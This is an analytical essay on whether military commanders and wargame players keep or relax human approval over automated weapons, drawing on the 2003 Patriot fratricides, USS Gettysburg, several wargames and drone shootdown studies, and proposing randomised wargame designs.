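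In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the operator accepted the identification and approved the shot. Scharre dates the incident to 24 March, while *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report on US Central Command's investigation, gives 22 March.

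According to *lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the battery was already under "weapons tight", a fairly strict order to fire only at targets identified as hostile, but kept the right to defend itself. It also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew knew less than usual about what was in the air. Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the rules of engagement.

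Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look at each target before the system could engage. But they left the batteries in automatic mode.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No shot | Fires after a person approves |
| **Automatic mode** | No shot | Fires unless a person stops it |

As long as the launchers were on standby, the mode made no visible difference. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a shot. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

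Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. Scharre describes the same sequence of events, but he consulted Hawley, so his account is not fully independent. In both accounts, commanders restricted the system's authority and an order unintentionally restored it. If the commanders had also switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, a person would still have had to approve the shot after that order.

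An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. A crew that believes it has fired at a ballistic missile has no reason to call the interceptor back.

The loss of the F/A-18 led to a much stricter rule. According to Hawley, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* says instead that commanders barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic modes. Commanders may have done both, but a ban on automatic modes alone would have let batteries approve their own shots. Hawley's account deserves more weight because the Army brought in Hawley's laboratory to assess what had gone wrong.

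These commanders readily tightened engagement authority after each loss, and the whole sequence took about two weeks. But the Air Force was taking authority away from Army crews, which may be easier than reversing one's own decision. The victims were also on the commanders' own side, and it is unclear whether the commanders would have acted as quickly after the deaths of foreign fishermen.

### Why might players leave a loose setting alone?

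One possible reason is that restoring human approval slows a player's response. A navy that restores it while its opponent stays on automatic fire ends up in the worst position in the earlier two-navies example. The Patriot units ran this risk in 2003. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the Air Force's rule in effect took the units out of the fight. No more missiles came, and the rule did no harm. Trench Art notes that Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles in the whole campaign and never sent up its jets. A commander losing a ship every hour might not have accepted the same rule.

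Players may also fear that taking back control will look weak. If a team switches to automatic fire to signal resolve, as players did in the RAND deterrence game, the opponent may take a return to human approval as backing down. The George Mason game offers some indirect support for this fear. Its China team played separately against the human deputies and against a committee simulated by GPT-4, which was mostly more cautious than the deputies. China attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands in the game against GPT-4 but backed down against the humans. Jaffer and Jones suggest that the outcomes differed because the humans were more aggressive.

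This was a single game, however, and the Americans who played China could follow some of the human team's discussions. The human team had also decided not to use force to defend those islands, so China was not responding to a firm promise to fight for them. A change of firing mode is also a much smaller signal than a crisis policy, and the opponent may not notice it.

A third difficulty is that people who have only been watching a machine may not know enough to take over. Hawley describes considerable evidence that supervisors of automated systems are slower to notice problems and take longer to resume control, but gives no sample sizes or response times. Scharre gives times for some accidents outside war. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another valve stuck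 open. During Apollo 13, astronauts and ground control took 17 minutes to trace the source of their strange instrument readings.

These accidents show that people with every reason to intervene can spend a long time working out what to change. They don't establish that automation caused the delay, because there is no comparison with people running the same equipment by hand. A tabletop exercise would hide much of the difficulty of working out what to change, because after an accident in the game the control team usually explains what happened, whereas a real crew would have to find out from its screens.

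The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado is often cited as an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that this bias and short decision times cause human-on-the-loop oversight to collapse under realistic conditions. But people sometimes disbelieve machines under great pressure. Scharre recounts how a new Soviet warning system showed five American missiles on their way in 1983, and the officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a malfunction. We can't infer from these two cases how common either response is, let alone how often a team would change a weapon's setting.

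Past success can make trust seem reasonable. After 1991 the Army reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and their training, despite anecdotal reports that automatic mode had nearly hit friendly aircraft. The 2003 record helps explain why crews would see few warning signs. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down only about one flight in 20,000. At that rate, a crew that watched 500 friendly flights would have a 98 percent chance of seeing no mistake. The crew's confidence would come almost entirely from flights the system had not fired at, which are little evidence of whether its next shot would be correct.

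It may also be nobody's job to review the setting. The tactical director's mistake in 2003 would fit this explanation, since a routine check of the mode before the launchers came to ready could have prevented the shot. But assigning someone to review it may not be enough. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile at 11:25, and that someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered a ceasefire, did not do so for almost five minutes.

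The crew of USS Gettysburg had not delegated engagement authority to a machine, so the case is only an analogy, but it suggests that a reviewer needs good information as well as authority. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the people on watch did not clearly understand which of their identification functions were working.

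### When other plans depend on the first choice

A setting is harder to reverse if other decisions depend on it. A navy that expects its ships to defend themselves automatically may send fewer escorts or move closer to the enemy. Going back to human approval would then mean moving ships as well as changing the setting.

RAND's 2025 cyber-crisis exercise offers a loose analogy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former officials, advised the US President. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, participants wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent it from acting elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to stop the AI from spreading. They thought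 doing both would be very hard.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups then said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. Smith and colleagues do not report that participants found it hard to abandon their earlier plans, but changing one's mind in a two-hour discussion is easier than recalling a fleet. The exercise shows how an early choice could close off a later one, but not that players would stick to the early choice. Although the exercise had no autonomy setting, its procedure is worth copying because the facilitator asked participants to look back at their first response, which wargame players seldom have to do.

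### Cautious settings can persist too

The Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017, about 14 years after the F/A-18 was lost. By then the Army had added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Scharre believed that the problems behind the two losses had been corrected. Hawley disagreed, because similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The long restriction could therefore reflect good judgement about a system that still made mistakes, or it could have persisted through inertia, which people usually worry about with loose settings.

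If changing settings were disruptive, players would be more reluctant both to delegate and to take control back. In the two-navies example, each navy should keep human approval only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose that any change of setting lowers a navy's payoff by 0.5 through confusion and retraining. A navy already on automatic fire should then restore approval only if it is more than 83 percent sure of the other's restraint, while a navy that still requires approval should loosen only if it is less than 50 percent sure. If both are 70 percent sure, neither should switch, even though one uses automatic fire and the other requires approval.

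Taking back control can also be a mistake. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervise the system too closely, and thinks automatic mode can be appropriate in that situation. A game that counted every return to human approval as a success would reward teams for overreacting to a single accident.

### A game move that would measure it

Organisers could test for persistence by randomly giving teams different settings and then putting them all in the same situation. A third of the teams would start with a human on the loop and a third with a human in the loop. Each of these teams would play one move under its setting, defending a group of ships against drones and fast boats. The remaining teams would read an account of that move without being given a setting.

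Letting teams choose their own starting setting would make the comparison unreliable, though it would seem more natural. Most might keep human approval, as Hoover's players seem to have done, and the few that loosened it would be those that trusted the machine most. Random assignment avoids this, as it did when CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI. Players may feel less attached to a setting they did not choose, but having each team adjust the limits on area and number of shots, and then sign the order, would help a little.

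All the teams would next learn that the same defence system, on automatic fire aboard an allied ship, has killed three people on a fishing boat, and that enemy attacks have become less frequent. Because the accident happens elsewhere, every team gets the same information. The teams would then have 10 real minutes to complete an order for the next 24 hours, on which they must tick "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". They could not keep the current setting by leaving the form blank.

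Suppose 70 percent of the teams that began with a human on the loop choose to keep that setting, but only 30 percent of the teams with no earlier setting choose it. The 40-point difference would measure how strongly the loose setting persists. If only 10 percent of the teams that began with a human in the loop chose to loosen, the 20-point difference from the teams with no earlier setting would measure how strongly the cautious setting persists. If about 30 percent of every group chose a human on the loop, the starting setting would have made no difference, and the teams that stayed loose would have done so because they preferred it.

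By the rough calculation used earlier for the Hoover game, reliably detecting a 40-point difference would take about 25 teams per group, or 75 in all. Detecting a 20-point difference would take about 98 per group, or nearly 300 in all, which is six times as many as Hoover's analysis covered. A first study could therefore realistically look only for large effects.

Later runs could examine the causes by changing one condition at a time:

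- **Speed:** The enemy either stays on automatic fire or credibly returns to human approval.
- **Appearing weak:** The enemy either learns of any change in the team's setting or cannot detect it.
- **Losing track:** Players either receive a clear summary of the accident or have to piece it together from radar logs.
- **Review:** The order either expires after each move or continues until someone changes it. For this comparison, some teams would need a form that they could leave blank.

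Organisers could first test the wording on AI players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame with such players, set in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. Such trials might reveal that a form is confusing, but they wouldn't show what people would choose.

Organisers should record each player's private choice before the discussion, the team's final order, how long the team took and the reasons it gave. Before handing out the form, they should ask every player which setting the weapon is currently in. Otherwise, if a team wrongly thinks a person already approves each shot, it will see no need to tighten anything, and an analyst would record that mistake as reluctance to take back control.

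## Do players foresee how an opponent will read their delegation?

Commanders sometimes lose track of their own weapons' settings, as the tactical director in Iraq apparently did in 2003. An opponent has even less information. It can see a warship and detect its radar, but it can't see the software instruction that determines whether the ship will wait for a person's approval before firing.

In RAND's deterrence game, players changed autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the conflict then escalated in ways they had not expected. It is unclear from the summaries of the game whether the opponent noticed the settings at all, so the escalation does not show that the opponent misread the signal. The nearest other evidence comes from wargames about remotely piloted drones, where the question is somewhat different.

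### A conflict that started with machines

The game in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* was set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), lead author Yuna Wong said the researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate just as fast. She said they had also speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody much caring.

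The table is based on a summary of play that Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published in December 2020. Much of the action takes place in the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls but China also claims.

| Action | What followed |
|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region. A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders | Little effect, because China's carriers are not very modern |
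| The US and Japan hold large exercises around the Senkakus, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China watches |
| On its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China starts unrestricted submarine operations and uses AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks, and the US and Japan send anti-submarine forces |
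| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | The US and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China launches a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus | The fleets suffer damage and casualties despite their missile defences and withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next. Wong recalled that the game changed after the first human deaths, which "really raised the temperature."

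The summaries don't give the number of players, the autonomy settings available to them, or the source of the Chinese AI's instructions. If the control team wrote those instructions, the odd one-ship blockade was part of the game's design, and only the Americans' bewilderment counts as an observation. If the Chinese players invented the blockade as something an AI might do, it shows how people imagine an AI would behave.

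### Sent, received, expected

RAND found that the players intended to send a signal. The exercises around the Senkakus look like an example, since the US and Japan held them to demonstrate their defences. But a navy near hostile missiles also has an ordinary reason to put its defences on automatic, so the choice may have served as both a signal and protection.

It is much less clear whether China received the signal. The Chinese players may not have known about the setting. They may have known and thought nothing of it, since ships have had automatic defences for decades. Or the signal may have worked, since China's next move left the fleet alone and targeted a port, as an opponent that took the fleet's defences seriously might do. China would have watched the exercises and done nothing in all three cases, so we can't tell from its reaction which is right.

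Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation likewise describes developments that neither side predicted. This surprise doesn't show that the players misjudged how the enemy would read a missile defence setting. In the sequence above, the escalation starts with the blockade and the submarine campaign, and nothing connects either to the setting on the American and Japanese ships.

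It is also hard to see what role speed played in that sequence. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the Sasakawa account describes no moment when a machine acted before people could stop it, and a submarine campaign normally leaves time to think. In that account, the escalation happened because nobody could tell the purpose of the machines' actions and because players found it easy to attack something with no people on board. RAND's finding may rest on details that the account leaves out. Judging by the account alone, the clearest case of inadvertent escalation is China's decision to shoot down uncrewed aircraft, which China could see as low-risk but which led the US and Japan to kill a submarine crew.

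The organisers could have separated the three questions with little effort. After each move, a team that changed a setting would write down what it wanted the opponent to conclude and what it expected the opponent to do next. The opposing team would write down which settings it thought the first team was using and why. Comparing the two teams' answers would show whether the opponent had understood the signal, and comparing the first team's prediction with the opponent's next move would show whether it had foreseen the response.

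### People deciding, machines at risk

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the US and Japan mostly kept decisions with people in the game and put machines at risk, whereas China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people in its submarine. RAND judged China's arrangement far more dangerous. It considered the US and Japanese arrangement less likely to escalate because people can stop a bad decision and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate.

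The sequence of play only partly supports this. The side with people in charge of its decisions deliberately caused the first deaths, after losing machines. China was also trying to change the situation, while the others were trying to preserve it. One game can't separate the effect of those aims from the effect of the machines.

RAND also found a drawback in the more cautious arrangement, which was that the US and Japan let China decide when to escalate. A player who knows this might delegate more to avoid looking passive, just as a team in the earlier Patriot discussion might refuse to tighten engagement authority for fear of looking weak.

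A ship's crew can itself be a signal. RAND suggests that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. An opponent can see that a government has accepted a risk when it puts 300 sailors in the way of an attack. Changing a line in a ship's software may also mean accepting a risk, but the opponent has to rely on the government's word for that.

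### What an opponent can see

Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that nobody can directly observe a system's level of autonomy. A destroyer looks the same in a satellite photograph whether humans are in, on or out of the loop of its defences. The best outside evidence is probably an extremely fast shot, but that comes too late to deter anyone, and an officer who had already decided to fire could have shot just as fast.

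Players miss signals that are much easier to see than delegation. *Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), by the defence consultancy Long Term Strategy Group, describes a game with human players, set in East Asia in 2020. In the game, China moved ballistic missile submarines into the Bohai Sea to signal resolve to the United States, but the Americans received no intelligence about the submarines and missed the signal.

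In a wargame, the umpires normally decide what intelligence each side gets, so they may have caused that failure. The same could be true of RAND's game. If the umpires never told the Chinese players about the missile defences, the players' silence is not evidence of how a real navy would read them. If the umpires announced the setting to everyone, they removed the main difficulty that a real signaller faces.

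The Soviet Perimeter system shows how long uncertainty about delegation can last. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would respond to signs of a nuclear attack by trying to contact the General Staff and, if it got no answer, would pass launch authority to local commanders. The Soviet Union deployed this standing delegation during the Cold War, but experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

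Even an opponent that knows the setting has to guess the reason for it. A navy that fears attack will put its missile defences on automatic, and so will a navy that is about to attack and expects retaliation. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the ships in front of it are about to attack. Suppose also that attackers always switch to automatic and that half of purely defensive navies do too. On seeing the switch, the opponent should raise its estimate to 18 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.55). If purely defensive navies always used automatic defences in a crisis, the estimate would stay at 10 percent. A standard practice therefore causes less alarm than a sudden change, but it is also a weaker way to show resolve.

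Laird (2020), in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, argues that moving autonomous weapons into position in a crisis could frighten an opponent into striking first, because the opponent would expect a sudden attack to leave it much weaker. Laird contributed to the RAND study, but the essay concerns a future confrontation between the United States and Russia and cites no players who reasoned this way. The argument is stronger for attack drones than for ship defences, which can't destroy an opponent's forces from a distance.

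Sometimes a machine will be interpreting the signals, and RAND expects machines to be worse at this than people, especially with signals of de-escalation. Laird warns that if one side slows its attacks to make room for talks, a weapon programmed to exploit every opening may treat the lull as a chance to attack. CNAS (2021) also warns that handing military operations to machines because people can't keep up could make a war harder to end. A team that delegates may therefore become worse at interpreting its opponent's signals, as well as harder to read.

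Keating had the impression that people see delegation as an escalation in itself, which is weak evidence that they expect it to look threatening. If players assume the opponent sees it the same way, they have foreseen one possible reading. However, players in the Hoover game were not asked to predict how the other side would react to a firing mode.

### The argument for tying one's own hands

A threat often fails because the opponent doubts that anyone will carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling, who also worked on wargames at RAND, considered a "little black box" that would respond to an attack automatically. An article in War on the Rocks quotes his reasoning that the more automatic such a device is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". With such a device, the opponent can no longer hope that a president will lose nerve at the last minute.

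Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* uses examples from military history to examine how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. The American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 is a useful example. President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, and Soviet leaders had to judge whether American captains would fire on a ship that refused to stop. If software had made that decision instead, it would have fired on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line, and Kennedy could not have stopped it.

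If Soviet leaders believed this, they would have a strong reason to turn their ships around. Kennedy's resolve would no longer matter, and Moscow would have the last chance to avoid a battle. In the earlier two-navies example, automatic fire was a way to avoid losing ships to a faster enemy. Here it makes a threat believable, and would do so even if a human crew could fire just as quickly.

But the effect depends on whether Soviet leaders believe the ships are automatic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think a human captain would fire at a ship crossing the line with a probability of 10 percent, and an automatic ship with a probability of 95 percent. They will turn back only if the overall risk of being fired on is above 50 percent. Before any announcement, they think there is a 30 percent chance that the American ships are automatic, so they put the risk at about 36 percent (0.3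 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) and keep sailing.

Kennedy then announces that the ships are automatic. A president with automatic ships would make this announcement 90 percent of the time, but a president with ordinary ships might well bluff, say 60 percent of the time. Soviet leaders should therefore raise their estimate that the ships are automatic only from 30 to 39 percent. The risk of being fired on rises to about 43 percent, and they keep sailing.

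If the announcement is true, this is the worst possible result. Kennedy has given up control without deterring the Soviet ships, which sail towards weapons that will almost certainly fire and start a battle neither government wanted. Stronger evidence could prevent this. If Soviet experts could run a test that automatic ships passed 90 percent of the time and ordinary ships only 10 percent, a pass would raise their estimate that the announcement is true from 30 to 79 percent, and the risk of being fired on to about 78 percent. The Soviet ships would then turn back.

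The test would not make the arrangement safe, because automatic fire also removes the chance to correct an error. During the real crisis, Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through without a search. A machine programmed to fire on every Soviet ship would have attacked it. The rule might exempt tankers, but the software would then have to recognise them correctly, and Moscow would have a reason to disguise other ships as tankers.

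Errors also weaken the threat. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sets out Schelling's requirements for a deterrent threat. The opponent has to understand the threat, believe it, value what it stands to lose, and be reassured that it won't be punished if it complies. A machine may make the threat believable but provide poor reassurance. If 200 innocent ships pass near the line and the software has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly attacking each one, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful attack (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). After such an attack, shipowners who obeyed the blockade would have less reason to think obedience protects them.

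Horowitz thinks leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate, especially where nuclear weapons are involved. If so, few would choose the irrevocable version of the blockade. They could announce automatic fire and secretly keep a person able to stop it, but opponents would expect this and so have one more reason to doubt the announcement. The players in RAND's game faced a milder problem. Automatic missile defence threatens incoming missiles, so an opponent that fires none has less to fear from it than a ship's crew approaching a blockade line has to fear from automatic fire.

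### What a drone shootdown can tell us

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these incidents to introduce "remote-controlled restraint". When a state loses a drone rather than a crew, its leaders should feel less need to damage the attacker's forces or protect their own reputation. They should also be less angry, and so less willing to take risks.

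Lin-Greenberg tested this by giving national security practitioners a scenario in which an enemy shoots down an American military aircraft. Each game was randomly assigned either a crewed aircraft or a drone, and the rest of the scenario was the same. Players discussed the incident and ended each game with a plan for how to respond, so Lin-Greenberg could check whether they talked about punishing the enemy, preventing further attacks or looking weak. Both the games and survey experiments with military officers supported the idea of restraint.

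Lin-Greenberg varied one fact and repeated the scenario with different people, so this is better evidence of what changes a response than RAND's single game. It suggests that an opponent who expects a milder reaction to the loss of a drone will often be right.

An opponent who expects little reaction to shooting down a drone will sometimes be wrong. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes cases in which a shootdown led to escalation. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, apparently expecting little reaction. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched cyber attacks on Iranian radar and missile systems. In 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the airbase the drone had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down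 an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences near Damascus.

The Forge calls this problem moral hazard, in which people take greater risks with machines because they don't expect to lose lives. This can be true even if Lin-Greenberg is right about restraint. Suppose an opponent attacks crewed aircraft in 10 of 100 encounters, and 60 percent of those attacks lead to retaliation, for a total of six cases. If it attacks drones in 40 of 100 encounters, and only 20 percent of those attacks lead to retaliation, the total is eight. Each attack on a drone is less likely to lead to retaliation, but using drones produces more retaliation overall.

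RAND's game fits this pattern loosely. China destroyed uncrewed aircraft, though it might have hesitated to kill pilots. The US and Japan did not sink the submarine after the first loss of an uncrewed ship, but did after further losses. Lin-Greenberg's scenario involves only one shootdown, so it can't show whether restraint survives repeated ones.

Remotely piloted drones are an imperfect stand-in for weapons that choose their own targets, because a person flies the drone and decides whether it fires. Using one therefore delegates no engagement authority. Lin-Greenberg's players were also responding to an attack on a machine. To learn whether players foresee how an opponent will read their delegation, we would need to know how opponents respond to an attack by a machine and whether the side that delegated had predicted that response.

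The two could differ a great deal, because the loss of a drone usually kills nobody, while a weapon on automatic fire may kill a crew and leave the victim's government unsure whether anyone intended it. The owner could blame a malfunction, but Horowitz notes how hard it is to convince an opponent that a software failure was an accident. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers and crew. The US government insisted it was an accident, but Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate, as The Forge recounts. The cruiser's crew had decided to fire despite conflicting data, so we can't tell from this case how Iran would have judged a machine's mistake. Iran might have accepted a software fault more readily than a captain's error, or it might have blamed the government that switched the software on.

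Lin-Greenberg's method would suit this question well. Every team would lose the same crewed aircraft, but some would learn that an enemy officer had approved the shot and others that an enemy weapon had fired by itself. A second set of teams, playing the enemy, would predict the response before seeing it. If they expected milder retaliation when the weapon had fired by itself, but the first teams retaliated equally in both versions, the enemy teams would have failed to foresee how their delegation would be read. In the CSIS experiment described earlier, knowing a rival's general level of AI made no observable difference to players' strategy, so it would not be surprising if retaliation did not differ here either.

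### Telling the other side

States could make settings easier to read by agreeing to disclose them. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Cold War agreement used notification and information sharing to prevent misunderstandings between navies, and Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. His version would encourage states to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and to notify each other about accidents. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

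CNAS (2024) sees promise in measures that the other side can verify and that build on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft, though it finds that successful measures of this kind have been rare. It recommends amending agreements between the United States and China to cover uncrewed systems. Rules about how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship are easier to check than rules about the boat's firing mode, because both sides can measure the distance.

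An inspection could show what a weapon can do and perhaps which mode it was in that day, but the crew could change the mode after the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring would solve this, but it would have to connect to a warship's defence controls, and few navies would give a rival that access in a crisis. Horowitz also worries that disclosure might reveal a system's capabilities or help a competitor improve its own.

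To reassure an opponent, a navy has to show that its weapon cannot fire without a person's approval, which means ruling out every other way it could fire. If the navy wants to deter the opponent with automatic fire, it has to show that nobody will intervene, including the officer who can switch the weapon off. A live demonstration would prove neither, because a weapon that fires by itself in an exercise may require approval the next day.

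## Would commanders decide as wargame players do?

Where wargame players had a clear choice, most seem to have kept human approval for each shot, but commanders may choose differently in a war. Nobody appears to have followed the same people from a game into an operation to see whether they chose the same way. The comparison therefore has to be indirect, based on how games differ from wars and on what armed forces were doing by late 2026.

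### How a game may distort the choice

None of the exercises tested the effects in this table, so they are judgements.

| Condition in the game | Probable effect on players, compared with commanders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No real danger | Delegate less | Nobody dies if approval takes too long |
| Time to discuss | Delegate less | A team can debate a shot that a crew would have to approve in seconds |
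| Observers present | Delegate slightly less | Keeping a person in charge is easy to defend in front of others |
| A role far above the player's own | Perhaps delegate less | Players may act as they imagine a careful official would |
| Few players from outside the United States and its allies | Unclear | Other forces may trust their machines or their officers more, or less |

Wargame players don't have to live with having killed a fishing crew, so a game may make them too willing to delegate attacks far from their own forces, even if it makes them too cautious about defending their own ship.

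Real danger also brings exhaustion. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks a machine that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still opposes letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat. This is one officer's considered view 17 years later, and we can't infer from it what Ramos would have delegated during the firefight.

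Time to discuss distorts some decisions more than others. Real officials also deliberate before they permit automatic fire, so the Hoover game is fairly realistic in this respect, but it would be a poor guide to what a crew does with that permission during an attack. In the U.S. Army War College podcast *HUMAN AGENCY IN THE AGE OF AUTONOMOUS SYSTEMS* (2026), Wilcox and Metcalf draw on numerous wargames to warn that machines may rush people into tactically efficient but strategically disastrous decisions. A facilitator who gives a team half an hour to discuss a decision removes most of that pressure.

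Commanders' decisions are also judged by others, though often later. USS Gettysburg shot down one friendly jet and nearly hit another, Task & Purpose reports. Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025). Expecting such an inquiry might make a captain want to check every shot personally, or rely on a machine in the hope of being blamed less. The proposed reprimand of the Patriot director in 2003 suggests that relying on a machine may not reduce the blame.

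The effects of rank and nationality are harder to guess. The George Mason game suggests that senior roles don't make players timid in general. UNIDIR's exercises included people from many countries but had no enemy to fight. The players who took China's side kept human approval in the Hoover game but left many battlefield decisions to AI in RAND's deterrence game, so the games offer little guidance on nationality.

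### Controls, repetitions and reasons

League and Dawson make the more basic criticism that many games can't show why players chose as they did. They looked at wargames whose designers call them analytic, meaning that the games test a hypothesis much as an experiment does. In most cases, the designers had not run enough baseline games for comparison, accounted for errors and biases, or adequately calculated whether their results could be due to chance. Players' backgrounds, their physical and mental state on the day, and the umpires' judgements all vary.

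In the first two versions of League and Dawson's game with AI players, both nuclear-armed states found ways to avoid war. Players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, which gave one side the explicit goal of settling the border dispute on its own terms. Payne had found frequent nuclear use in his simulations, but League and Dawson's first two versions differed from his in at least two ways. They set no goals, and they let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. With only a few runs, League and Dawson couldn't tell which difference mattered.

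The goals and options that players are given could matter just as much for delegation. Hoover gave every human team the same ranked priorities and the same seven orders, including a ready-made compromise between auto-fire and full human control. We don't know how many teams would have kept human approval if they had been given other priorities or had written their own orders. This criticism is still less damaging to Hoover's game than to the others, because it had 48 teams and assigned the briefings at random, though it could detect only large effects. The criticism is much more damaging to RAND's deterrence game, because its published account describes a single course of play, with no comparison game in which people approved every shot. It therefore can't show that the autonomy settings caused the escalation.

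League and Dawson also think games give players a strong bias towards action, which would counteract most of the effects in the table. Someone who gives up a day to play a game about a new AI defence system probably wants to see it work, whereas a real commander can leave it switched off. Keating's team did turn the system on, but still required a person to give the order to fire. The bias might explain why they turned it on, but it makes their decision to require a human order more impressive.

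Panda and Reddie made a case for games a few months before League and Dawson's essay. They hope to uncover players' reasoning, including which intelligence players discount and whether working in a team makes them more or less aggressive. A survey or an experiment that records only the final choice would miss this. In the CSIS exercise, for example, players wanted to attack the systems supporting a rival's decisions to slow the crisis down. A questionnaire offering "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" could not have recorded that idea.

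A single game can show that experienced people will consider an option nobody had listed, but not how many commanders would choose it or whether a player's stated reason was the real one. Panda and Reddie themselves suggest searching debrief notes for places where players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. League and Dawson's criticism rules out nearly every exercise so far as evidence of how often commanders would delegate. But the reasoning in those exercises is still a good guide to what larger ones should test.

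The two pairs also disagree about how to get more repetitions. League and Dawson accept that a full set of experiments would be too large for human players, and want to use AI players after calibrating them. Panda and Reddie's objection to games between AI models is especially strong for delegation, because games with a machine in the person's seat don't measure how far a person will trust a machine, however many are played. Calibrating the AI players would also take a good number of games with people.

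### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows what forces do when they constantly lose communications. Both sides jam the radio links to small attack drones, and hills and buildings block the signal as a drone descends, so a drone may lose contact just before it reaches its target. Ukrainian forces have responded by fitting some drones with software for the last part of the attack. By 2025, the operator of such a drone usually chose and locked on to a target on a video screen, and the software then steered the drone there even if the link failed.

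In this arrangement, the operator keeps engagement authority but lets the software steer. This resembles the earlier order to continue against approved targets, but leaves much less time for the situation to change. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A ceasefire is very unlikely to begin in that time, but a civilian could walk into view or the software could switch to the wrong vehicle.

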